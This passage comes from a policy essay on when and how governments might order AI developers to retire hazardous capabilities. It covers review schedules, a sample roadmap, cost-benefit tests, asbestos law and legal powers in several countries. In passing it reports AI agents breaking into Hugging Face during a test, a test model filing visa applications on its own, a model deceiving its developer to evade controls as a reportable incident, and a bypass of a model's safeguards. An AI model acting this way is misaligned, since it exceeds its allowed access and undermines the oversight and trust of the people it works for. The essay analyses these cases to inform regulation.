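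The accord also has no penalties. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that misses the January date will face bad publicity and perhaps closer attention from the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The accord adds no further consequence for missing a second date. Companies that did not sign have even less to lose. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the same meeting and did not sign.

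Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law. A natural time to decide is when a federal task force reports on the risks and opportunities of AI. The task force was announced on 4 October and has 120 days, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027, just after the companies' last deadline. If the report listed which companies had met each deadline and proposed a common test, the accord could serve as the start of a roadmap.

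### How often to review

Four years is a reasonable interval between reviews of the ozone layer because a CFC molecule does the same damage today as it did in 1987, and a chemical plant takes years to build. The harm a hazardous AI capability can do changes over time, and developers can build the capability faster than a chemical plant. On the Firefox test, Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote about six times as many working exploits as the earlier Opus 4.8. A review held between the two releases would have been badly out of date as soon as Opus 5 came out. The test also becomes less reliable over time, because developers may train later models on its answers.

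A simple calculation gives an upper limit. In the worst case, something changes the day after a review, so officials find out only at the next one and then need time to act. To respond before the capability has spread, they need

review interval ≤ time the capability takes to spread − time needed to act.

If open-weight models match a new capability after nine months, and officials need three months to change a rule and have developers comply, reviews have to take place at least every six months. If the capability might spread in six months, they have to take place at least every three. Nobody knows these times in advance, so it is safer to start with reviews every three months and to hold an extra one after a serious incident, a major new model, or the release of an open-weight model that passes the threshold.

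Quarterly reviews would have to be much smaller than the ozone assessments, which take hundreds of scientists far longer than three months to write. Each quarter, reviewers could repeat a fixed set of hidden tests and check whether the substitutes, the users or the threat had changed. They could write a fuller assessment once a year. Constant rule changes would give developers an excuse to wait, as uncertainty did in EPA's early-reduction offer, so governments should change the rules after a quarterly review only if its results cross a limit published in advance.

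Reviews can become less frequent as the work nears completion. In 2026 the members of the Montreal Protocol reduced regular reporting by two technical committees, including the one on the pesticide methyl bromide, to once every two years. An AI roadmap could similarly move to reviews every six months after, say, four in a row had found no sign of the capability.

### A specimen roadmap

Suppose a government wants general-purpose models to lose the ability to design dangerous DNA that passes gene-synthesis companies' checks, a skill few people lawfully need. The government appoints one assessor for all developers and funds it through a fee on them, so that no developer chooses or pays its own. In the United States, the assessor might be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already leads evaluations of unreleased models from several companies, according to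 GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The dates and figures below are illustrative, and the dates count from the day the roadmap is published.

| Deadline | Milestone | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Developers list every model that might have the skill, including unreleased ones, and where each copy of the weights is | The assessor finds no missing model or copy when it checks the list against cloud providers' records |
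| Month 2 | The assessor sets a baseline for each model | Success rate on unpublished design tasks, using harmless stand-ins, with safeguards off |
| Month 3 | Developers block the skill for everyone except approved testers of the checks | The assessor, posing as an ordinary customer, succeeds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts |
| Month 6 | Developers remove the skill from every general-purpose model on sale, or take the model off sale | On new tasks with safeguards off, each model scores no better than an older model that lacks the skill, even after the assessor has tried to train it back |
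| Month 12 | Developers delete the old weights | The assessor confirms the deletion of every copy on the list |

The month 3 measure takes a lot of testing. If the assessor makes 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 1 in 1,000. This result applies only to the kinds of request the assessor tried, and real attackers will try others.

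Month 6 is the hardest deadline, because developers may not know how to remove the skill reliably. A developer that is trying in good faith could apply once for three more months if it hands over the data from its failed attempts and still meets the month 3 measure. After that extension, it would have to take the model off sale until it passed.

The escalation rule starts when the assessor publishes a finding that a developer has missed a milestone. The developer has 14 days to correct the failure or show that the finding is wrong. On day 15, it must limit the model to approved testers and may not release any new model with the skill. On day 45, it must take the model off sale. If a developer refuses to list or submit a model, the assessor treats that model as having the skill. Each step takes effect without a further decision. A minister can pause the process once for each missed milestone,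 for up to 30 days, and must publish reasons to do so. The legislature would have to create these powers before the roadmap begins, because threatening to seek them later would bring back the uncertainty that weakens a voluntary stage.

Approved testers would get one-year exemptions, each for a named organisation and a stated purpose. To renew, a tester would have to show, three months before the end date, that no specialised tool could do the job. If the assessor had not decided by the end date, the exemption could continue for at most 30 days. No exemption would be permanent, however harmless it looked at the start, because of what happened with feedstock chemicals.

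A developer or user could ask for the skill to be restored by arguing that the original finding was wrong or no longer holds. For example, the test may have given credit for designs that would never work, or gene-synthesis companies may now catch the dangerous ones. The assessor would repeat the tests within 60 days and publish the result. If the new tests did not support the hazard finding, the skill would return to approved users first and to everyone else after the next quarterly review, unless that review found a problem. Claude Fable 5 similarly returned to service with conditions after its suspension in June 2026.

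Restoring a skill becomes expensive once developers have deleted the weights, because they may have to train it again. Deletion therefore comes last, after at least three quarterly reviews that could have overturned the finding. Until then, the old weights should stay offline, under strong protection against theft. If a developer cannot protect them that well, it should delete them as soon as the assessor has finished its baseline tests, and accept the cost of retraining if the finding turns out to be wrong.

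## Deciding when compulsion is justified

The specimen roadmap begins after a legislature has decided to make developers retire a capability. That decision needs its own test, because an order ends lawful uses along with dangerous ones. The test should specify what evidence officials need to collect before they act and what a developer could show to prevent the order.

### Six conditions

A government should order the retirement of a capability only if all of these conditions hold.

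1. The harm would be severe or irreversible. The evidence is a result from outside testers, using hidden tasks with safeguards off, and a credible route from that result to serious harm. Officials do not need certainty. Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* describes a ruling on an American pollution law in which the judges read the word "may" as covering possible danger, provided the risk was "serious and real, not hypothesized". A working attack on a current browser would meet that standard for AI, but speculation about a future model would not.
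2. Voluntary effort and incentives leave too much risk, or would take too long. Officials can show this with repeated measurements against a baseline, a record of missed milestones, and an estimate of how soon the capability will spread. Segerson and Miceli's model predicts weak voluntary effort when a law looks unlikely, but a prediction is no substitute for measuring. Norway had good evidence by 2011, because five years of security rules had not reduced the number of its cesium blood irradiators.
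3. Holdouts undo the restraint of others. The best evidence is where misusers go. When one provider closes an attacker's account, officials can ask other providers whether the same attacker has turned up there. If only one developer has the capability, this condition does not apply.
4. A substitute exists, or society can bear the loss. Users should try the substitute beside the original in their own work, and officials should list the users it does not suit. They should also test it for hazards of its own.
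5. The government can enforce the order. It needs to know who holds copies of the model, have a test that shows whether the capability is gone, and have legal power over the developers. An order to a developer cannot retire a model that the public has already downloaded, although it can stop the next version.
6. No milder measure would do. Officials have to estimate how much risk would remain under each serious alternative, such as vetted access or stronger protection for the weights. Comparing a ban with doing nothing is not enough.

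### Putting the test into numbers

These conditions supply the terms of a simple comparison. Compulsion is worthwhile if

(yearly risk without the order − yearly risk with it) × harm > added yearly cost of the order.

The risk is the annual chance of a serious event, and the harm is the damage that event would cause. The added cost covers testing and enforcement, plus all losses to developers and lawful users. "Without the order" means under the best milder measure that officials could realistically put in place.

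Nobody knows these risks precisely, so it helps to calculate how much an order would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. If an order costs $500 million a year and the event it is meant to prevent would cost $10 billion, the order has to reduce the yearly probability of that event by at least 5 percentage points. Officials who disagree about the exact reduction may still agree on whether it meets that threshold.

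Suppose ten providers sell models with the same hazardous skill, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of enabling a serious misuse. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one serious misuse is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3 per cent a year. Nine providers then retire the skill voluntarily and the tenth refuses. The table shows what an order against the tenth would achieve, assuming that it ends the remaining risk.

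| Share of the nine providers' misusers who move to the tenth | Yearly risk that remains | Expected yearly harm the order would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | $200 million |
| One in ten | 3.8% | $380 million |
| Half | 10.5% | $1.05 billion |
| All | 18.3% | $1.83 billion |

If the order costs $500 million a year, it is worthwhile only if at least about 17 per cent of misusers move to the tenth provider. If they all move, the nine retirements achieve nothing by themselves, and each year spent waiting for the tenth provider to retire the capability voluntarily costs society $1.33 billion more than an order would.

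The order prevents less harm if misusers can switch to another model. Suppose they have all moved to the tenth provider, and half would switch to an open-weight model from abroad once that provider closed. The yearly risk would then fall only from 18.3 to 9.6 per cent. The order would still prevent about $870 million of expected harm, which is enough to justify it, but it would prevent none if all the misusers switched.

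The result also depends on the assumption that the providers' safeguards fail independently. If a single trick gets round the safeguards of all ten providers, those safeguards will tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where they always fail together, the yearly risk is 2 per cent whether there are ten providers or one, so retiring the capability at nine of them removes no risk, even if no misuser switches to the remaining provider.

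Unlike retiring AI models, retiring dangerous devices lowers the risk roughly in proportion to the number removed. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a cesium irradiator, and each machine has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of being stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 9.5 per cent. If 94 hospitals give up their machines, it falls to 0.6 per cent, a reduction of about 94 per cent. A determined thief might turn to one of the six remaining machines, but would have to travel there and get past its guards. Someone misusing an AI model only has to open another account to switch to a different one. Compelling the last few owners is therefore often more useful for AI than for machines, even though the American cesium programme could do well without compulsion.

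### Whether a levy could replace an order

A levy on the tenth provider might achieve the same result with less force. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator that is unsure of firms' costs should put a price on pollution and when it should fix the amount. A price limits what a firm will spend to avoid each additional unit of pollution but leaves the size of the cut uncertain, while a fixed amount settles the cut but leaves its cost uncertain. The regulator should choose whichever would do less damage if it misjudged firms' costs.

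In the simplest version of Weitzman's model,

advantage of a price = σ² × (C − B) ÷ 2C².

Here C is how quickly the cost of cutting one more unit rises, B is how quickly the benefit of one more unit falls, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs. Suppose each unit costs $1 more to cut than the one before, and the regulator's estimate of each unit's cost is equally likely to be $20 too high or $20 too low, which makes σ² 400. If each unit brings 20 cents less benefit than the one before, setting a price is better than fixing the amount by $160. If each brings $5 less, fixing the amount is better by $800.

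For the ten providers, the choice between a levy and an order depends on whether misusers switch providers. If they don't, each retirement reduces the combined risk by between 1.7 and 2 percentage points. A levy then works reasonably well, because even if one provider pays it and keeps the capability, the others' retirements still reduce the risk. If misusers switch freely, nearly all the benefit comes when the last provider retires the capability. An order is then safer, because almost all the benefit is lost if the levy is set slightly too low. Weitzman's formula assumes that costs and benefits change smoothly, so it cannot measure such a sudden change, but his reasoning about serious mistakes still applies.

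The main danger of an order is that it applies even when retirement costs far more than officials expected. If they expected a cost of $500 million a year and it turns out to be $5 billion, a developer facing a levy would pay it and keep using the capability, while one facing an order would have to stop. This is a good reason to allow exemptions and early reviews when the cost is very uncertain.

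### Acting before an irreversible step

Waiting for better evidence is usually sensible, because officials can act later if the risk proves real. This stops being true when a developer is about to publish a model's weights.

Suppose publishing a model would bring $1 billion of benefits, but officials see a 5 per cent chance that it has a hazardous capability that would cause $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, so publication has a net value of $500 million and a permanent ban would be a mistake. Now suppose six months of testing would settle whether the model has the capability, but the delay would reduce the benefits to $800 million. The developer would publish the model if it proved safe, and the government would stop publication if it did not. Waiting is therefore worth 95 per cent of $800 million, or $760 million, which is $260 million more than publishing at once.

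Economists call this extra amount option value. It comes from keeping a choice open until better information arrives. It can justify a temporary order where the evidence is too weak for a permanent one, but its size depends on how much officials can learn. In this example, the delay is worthwhile only if testing has at least about a 43 per cent chance of settling the question. If the government has no suitable test or no staff to run it, the delay wastes $200 million.

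The option value is smaller while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw access if testing goes badly. Some remains, because thieves may take the weights and some attacks do lasting damage.

The effects of an order can be irreversible too. A developer that deletes its weights may be unable to afford to train the model again, and specialists who lose their jobs may not come back. An order made early on weak evidence should therefore only keep things as they are, for instance by forbidding publication.

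### Asbestos and the burden of proof

A government that has done this analysis well may still lose in court, depending on what the law requires it to prove. A clear example is the American attempt to ban asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral whose dust causes cancer when inhaled.

EPA began work on the ban in 1979. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 the agency ordered almost all asbestos products off the market in three stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

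Asbestos companies challenged EPA's ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) and won. The Fifth Circuit relied on a clause in the Toxic Substances Control Act that required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. A total ban was the most burdensome measure available, so EPA had to show that every milder one would fail. It had rejected warning labels and controlled workplace use without calculating how many lives they would save or at what cost. It had compared five versions of the ban, but these differed only in their dates. The judges said that EPA should have started with the mildest option and could not "skip several rungs". They in effect turned something like Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid into a legal duty. A legislature could create the same obstacle if it wrote the three-stage sequence into an AI law without saying when officials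 may skip a stage.

Some of EPA's mistakes would have been serious under any standard. It counted only the lives saved until 2000, then used later lives it had not counted to defend very expensive parts of the ban, such as the ban on asbestos pipe, which would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. EPA also refused to consider the dangers of substitutes, including some known carcinogens. It banned some products that had no substitute, arguing that the ban would encourage companies to invent one and that it could grant waivers if they did not. The judges accepted that bans can encourage invention, but objected that a user would have to persuade EPA to grant the waiver.

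After that defeat, EPA stopped using the law to ban chemicals, and lawyers long considered it a dead letter, as Rothschild (2024) recounts. Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The U.S. Code's *Prioritization, risk evaluation, and regulation of chemical substances and mixtures* now requires EPA to restrict a chemical "to the extent necessary" to end an unreasonable risk, and the clause no longer includes the words "least burdensome". EPA must also disregard cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

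Under the new law, the agency banned several remaining uses of chrysotile, the most common kind of asbestos, in March 2024. By then the country's use of raw asbestos had fallen by more than 99.9 per cent from its peak in the early 1970s. According to EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), the main users were eight chlorine plants, which would have to invest about $3 billion to convert. EPA expected the plants to convert eventually anyway, so it estimated the rule's net effect on the industry at between a saving of $1 million and a cost of $43 million a year. The cancer benefits it could measure were only $3,000 to $6,000 a year. EPA did not count other health benefits, and lower electricity use could bring cleaner air worth millions of dollars.

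So a ban that would have saved at least 148 lives failed, while one with tiny measured cancer benefits is in force. The different burden of proof explains much of this contrast, although no court has fully tested the 2024 rule. EPA considered rewriting the rule under President Trump but dropped the plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (November 2026), the Fifth Circuit then dismissed every challenge because no challenger had properly shown that the rule injured its members. The dismissal leaves EPA's authority unsettled, as National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* notes.

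Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down a rule that banned most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers. That rule also rested on the 2016 law. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* reports that the judges required substantial evidence that a ban was "necessary" and found that EPA had not properly considered feasible alternatives. The agency had assumed that companies could not comply with stricter exposure limits. American courts may therefore still ask why a milder measure would fail, even without the old clause. ADAO (2026), a campaign group that took part in the asbestos case, reported that a government lawyer told the court it was unclear when EPA could ever ban a chemical if it could not ban asbestos.

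An AI law should divide the burden of proof more carefully. The 1989 ban took EPA ten years to prepare, far longer than the commercial life of any AI model. If officials had to estimate the cost of every alternative before acting, the model would probably be obsolete before they finished. But if they had to prove almost nothing, they could ban capabilities without good reason. The law could require the government to prove that the capability is present and hazardous, then give the developer a fixed time to show that a milder measure would control the risk, since the developer knows its own safeguards best. A real possibility of serious harm could be enough for a temporary order, but a permanent one should require stronger evidence.

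### The case for vetting and recall

Many supporters of compulsion want governments to use it before anyone has proved a capability hazardous. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States should examine the most powerful models before release and block those that fail, as it already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Developers can abandon voluntary testing whenever they like. Sexton also argues that the government intervenes even under current law, so the choice is whether it compels developers under a predictable law or without one. In June 2026, the government forced Claude Fable 5 offline after another company reported a way round the model's safeguards, although no systematic evaluation had found Fable more dangerous than its rivals.

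Vetting demands far more of a government than retirement does, because it means deciding whether each powerful model is safe as a whole, whereas a retirement order deals with one capability that testers have already found. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million. He also concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide, while new AI models appear every few months. And a check before public release does not control what a model does inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Mandatory testing still looks worthwhile because it would produce much of the evidence that a retirement decision needs, but a government could require the tests without making every release wait for its approval.

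Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues for recall powers, although its subject is AI companions and their effects on children. Most recalls of cars, medicines and other products are voluntary. Brookings argues that the power to order a recall is useful mainly because its existence gives companies a reason to test carefully beforehand. It also helps careful companies, which now lose customers to less careful competitors.

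Recall could work better for a model that runs on its developer's servers than it does for cars, since the developer can change or withdraw the model for every customer at once. It works badly for open-weight models, whose copies the developer cannot retrieve. Brookings would also make companies prove that a withdrawn product is safe before selling it again. No test can prove that a model lacks a capability, so an AI law would have to say how much testing is enough, or a recall could become a permanent ban.

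### The case against compulsion

Opponents worry most about lost innovation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object to rules that apply to every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. As computing gets cheaper, such rules cover a growing number of ordinary models, which could hold back innovation and distract a government that already lacks technical expertise. They can also miss capable small models. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at coding, but almost certainly used too little computation to fall under the Californian bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan examine. Governments also hear about attacks that an AI model made possible, but seldom about software flaws that nobody repaired because the model was unavailable.

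This is a strong argument against broad rules but a weaker one against retiring a capability that testers have measured. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should help governments gather evidence before dangers are obvious, and they would apply it to large developers. In July 2025, they thought dangerous properties were still too unclear to define in law. That is still largely true of a tendency to deceive, but much less true of skill at cyberattack, since Astra has broken into a current browser. The argument still largely holds when a developer cannot remove a dangerous skill without damaging general coding ability. In the formula, that loss counts against the order, and it may well be large enough to rule the order out.

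Compulsion may also protect the largest companies from competition. A rule that costs $20 million a year to comply with would take 0.1 per cent of the income of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. A large developer might support the rule for that reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so a rule based on spending could exempt small companies. But a retirement order cannot exempt a small developer that has the hazardous capability, because people who want to misuse it would turn to that developer. It would be better for the government to pay for the developer's tests than to exempt it.

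Officials might also use their powers to punish critics or help favoured companies. Sexton thinks the June order gave at least the appearance of this. He considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similar in capability to Fable 5, but the government treated the two very differently, and Anthropic had recently fallen out with the Department of War. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. A law could limit abuse by requiring officials to apply the same published test to every developer, give reasons, and let orders expire. Developers would also need a court willing to hear them, and the dismissal of the asbestos challenges shows that a case can end without a ruling on whether the government acted lawfully. Some risk of abuse would remain under any law, which counts against compulsion, but the risk is smaller when the power covers a single defined capability.

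If American developers retire a capability and Chinese developers keep it, attackers can switch to Chinese models while American defenders lose a useful tool. An order might also drive the work abroad or into secret government programmes, where outsiders would know less about it. This is a serious objection to retiring cyberattack skills, and another reason to prefer restricting access to them. The objection is much weaker for the skill of getting dangerous DNA past gene-synthesis companies' checks, because no country gains an economic or military lead by offering that to the public. A country that keeps a capability may still not gain a lead, because a foreign government may steal the model's weights. A government that needs the capability for defence could keep one well-guarded copy of a model that has it and retire it from commercial models, though that would not help private defenders.

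### When to skip the earlier stages

Baldwin and Black would let a regulator go straight to strong measures when a risk is potentially catastrophic. But the size of the possible harm isn't a sufficient reason, because a government that has time to ask loses little by asking. It should go straight to an order only if these further conditions hold:

- Somebody is about to take a step that nobody can reverse, and the voluntary and incentive stages would take longer than the time left.
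- Tests already show that the capability is probably present and hazardous, or officials have good grounds for suspicion and can finish the tests while a temporary order is in force.
- The order stops only the irreversible step and ends on a fixed date unless officials renew it and publish their reasons.

A government can shorten the earlier stages because of a developer's record, even when nothing irreversible is about to happen. If a developer has already broken a promise to retire the same capability and cannot show that it tried, a second voluntary stage mostly gives it more time. A developer that failed because it didn't know how to remove the capability needs technical help, and should restrict access in the meantime.

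Suppose a developer announces that it will publish a model's weights in ten days, and outside testers have found that the model can design dangerous DNA that passes DNA synthesis companies' checks. Officials can ask the developer to wait while they draft an order. If the developer agrees, and officials can verify that the weights have stayed private, they don't need the order. If it refuses or doesn't reply within two days, they can forbid publication for 90 days but let the developer keep offering the model to customers through its own servers, with the dangerous capability blocked. Officials should not pay the developer to wait, because other developers might then announce plans to publish to get paid too.

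If officials have reason to think the developer would publish as soon as they contacted it, they should issue the order first and hold the discussion afterwards. In either case, they would use the 90 days to finish the tests and apply all six conditions. If they could not justify retirement or an extension by then, the order would lapse and the developer could publish.

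## Choosing the legal power and drafting the order

An official who has satisfied all six conditions still needs a law that permits the order, and few laws do. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop something. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover a system that is already running. The others mostly suspend a service or end a customer's right to use it. Governments therefore sometimes use powers written for other purposes, as the United States did with export controls in June 2026.

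Perez also examined whether harmful systems keep running because nobody has the legal power to stop them. He had two language models from rival companies classify 1,400 reported incidents, and settled their disagreements himself or by fixed rules. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 incidents, and in 972 of those nothing stopped the system. In 632 of the 972, the system could have been stopped if somebody had first supplied a missing power or technology. Legal or institutional authority was missing in four fifths of those 632 cases.

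The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agentic cases, though only six of those 30 involved software agents and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots. Perez also chose to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, which raises the overall figure. The study is decent evidence that officials often lack authority, but it provides little evidence about hazardous capabilities.

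### What the EU can order

The EU AI Act separates AI systems from the general-purpose models on which companies build them. The European Commission's *Article 79* page describes how national regulators deal with dangerous systems. A regulator with good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the regulator must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company does too little, the regulator restricts or removes the system in its own country and notifies the other countries' regulators. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another country's regulator objects within three months, or within 30 days if the case involves a practice the Act bans outright.

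This process is slower than the 15-day limit suggests, because the limit applies only after the regulator has found a breach, and Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation that comes first. A separate article lets regulators act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

A hazardous capability usually belongs to the model, so it comes under the Commission's authority. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can begin by asking the developer for documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Commission's scientific panel warns of a serious risk, its AI Office can demand access to the model and test it, or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may hold talks with the developer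 first and make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

According to Perez, the power to restrict, withdraw or recall is the only binding provision in his survey that applies to a general-purpose model itself. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of at most €600 million, and if it earned more than that from the capability, it could pay a single fine and still profit. A penalty that grew with each day of delay would suit an order better.

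Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the Act will also require those systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. Only the people overseeing the system may use it, and no public authority can order them to.

### What American officials can order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already made companies destroy AI models, though for reasons unrelated to what the models could do. The FTC enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had misled users about face recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms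 derived from the data.

These settlements are useful precedents because they required companies to give up their models as well as their data, and a model keeps working after its training data is gone. But neither company fought the remedy in court, and both cases depended on how the company had obtained its data. The precedents would not cover a developer that trained a dangerous model lawfully unless it had, for example, deceived customers about its safeguards.

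State laws give officials information but no power to act on it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in its current form in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If anyone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Officials can seek civil penalties for failing to report, but Perez finds that neither these two laws nor state AI laws in general let them interrupt the model. He did not survey Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI describes as sharing the core requirements of the California and New York laws.

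California's AI Transparency Act comes closer. A company that licenses its AI system must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if it knows the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-made content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix them. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The demand came after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* traces the requirement to a statement the group gave Axios describing reporting as a national security duty. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026)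 calls the result a binding regulatory system, but the coverage names no penalty or way of checking compliance. Until an official publishes a legal basis, it is safer to treat the demand as strong political pressure than as a mandate.

The Force's own powers are equally unclear. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, said nobody yet knew whether its leader would set safety standards or review advanced models. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the group a role in enforcing the White House Accord. President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and said existing courts can deal with wrongdoing. But courts mostly act after harm has happened, and someone has to bring a case.

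### Powers in other countries

Of the national laws in Perez's survey, Vietnam's, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order these steps when necessary. For systems that were running before the law took effect, a finding that they risk serious harm is enough, even without an incident.

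South Korea lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because no single agency is responsible for it.

In China, regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Under rules on human-like AI that took effect in July 2026, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Perez thinks the Chinese rules were designed to control information, so they can close a service to the public without stopping the model behind it. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so a British official would have to find a suitable power in another law.

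### What the companies propose

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for an American law in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's plan provision by provision. The plan would require developers to submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. But the centre could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. If developers submitted 15 models in a year and the centre had enough staff to evaluate only 10 in time, the other five could be released without evaluation.

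OpenAI's plan would also replace state laws that deal with the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override California's law years before the federal tests exist. The plan includes liability for severe harm with no blanket exemption, which could give developers a reason to act on a bad test result. However, it doesn't define "severe risk" and gives little detail about how the liability would work.

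Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests covering cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Two days after the plan appeared, the government took Anthropic's own models offline by other means. The company contested that order, but said it accepted a power to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

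Both plans come from companies that the law would regulate. OpenAI's would spare it a government veto and a set of differing state laws. Anthropic's would be easier for a rich company to comply with than for a new competitor, and Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Self-interest doesn't make either proposal wrong, but legislators should get cost estimates and test thresholds from somebody else. The power to reverse a release is the more useful idea for retirement, because a developer may discover a hazardous capability only after customers have the model.

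A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create part of this power. It would require large developers to be able to stop running a model, cut off access, suspend a particular use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after a defined incident. The bill had not become law when Perez wrote in October 2026. Its main gap is that the Secretary could act only after an incident, even though a test can show that a model is hazardous before anyone misuses it.

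### Drafting the order

If a legislature gives one agency the power to order retirement and an independent assessor tests the models, the agency can make a temporary order during testing and a final order once the case is proved. Naming one agency avoids the Korean problem, although it leaves developers more exposed if that agency is biased or badly run. The ten clauses below would suit a skill such as designing dangerous DNA that passes gene-synthesis companies' checks.

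#### Target

> This order applies to the capability defined in Schedule 1, in the model named in Schedule 2 and in every copy or modified version of that model. It binds anyone who holds the weights, runs the model for others or distributes it.

The schedules would contain the measured test and the model's name. The clause binds people according to what they control, because legal labels such as "provider" can move from one company to another. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, even if another firm still runs the underlying model.

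An agent can also depend on several companies. Perez lists six places where somebody could interrupt it: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Stopping one may leave the rest working, and instructions the model has already sent may still be carried out. For open-weight models, the most useful recipients of an order are the websites that distribute them. No instrument in the survey addresses these websites, but a 2014 European court ruling set a precedent by making Google remove certain links from its search results while the original pages stayed online.

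An order that defines its target broadly burdens companies that did nothing wrong. For example, a cloud provider might have to search its customers' files. Developers will also dispute how much someone can modify a model before it becomes a new one.

#### Trigger

> The agency may make a temporary order if the assessor finds that the model meets the threshold in Schedule 1, if the model has used the capability without authorization, or if its holder refuses to submit it for testing within five days.

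Many existing rules let the company decide whether the trigger has been met. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves which risks are unacceptable. The draft gives that decision to the assessor and lets anyone supply evidence, because outsiders may notice a problem before the developer does. For example, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July break-in without knowing that it came from OpenAI's agents.

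Letting anyone report a hazard invites false alarms, including from competitors. Railways have this problem with emergency handles, and one British operator counted 219 malicious uses in 2018. An outside report should therefore lead to a quick test. Governments should issue an order only on the basis of that test or a confirmed incident.

#### Standard of proof

A temporary order requires credible evidence of a serious risk. For a final order, the agency must show that the model more likely than not has the capability and that the capability is hazardous. The holder may then show that a milder measure would control the risk.

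The two standards differ because the cost of a mistake differs. Let L be the loss from stopping a harmless model and H the net benefit of stopping a hazardous one. An order is worthwhile if

probability that the model is hazardous > L ÷ (L + H).

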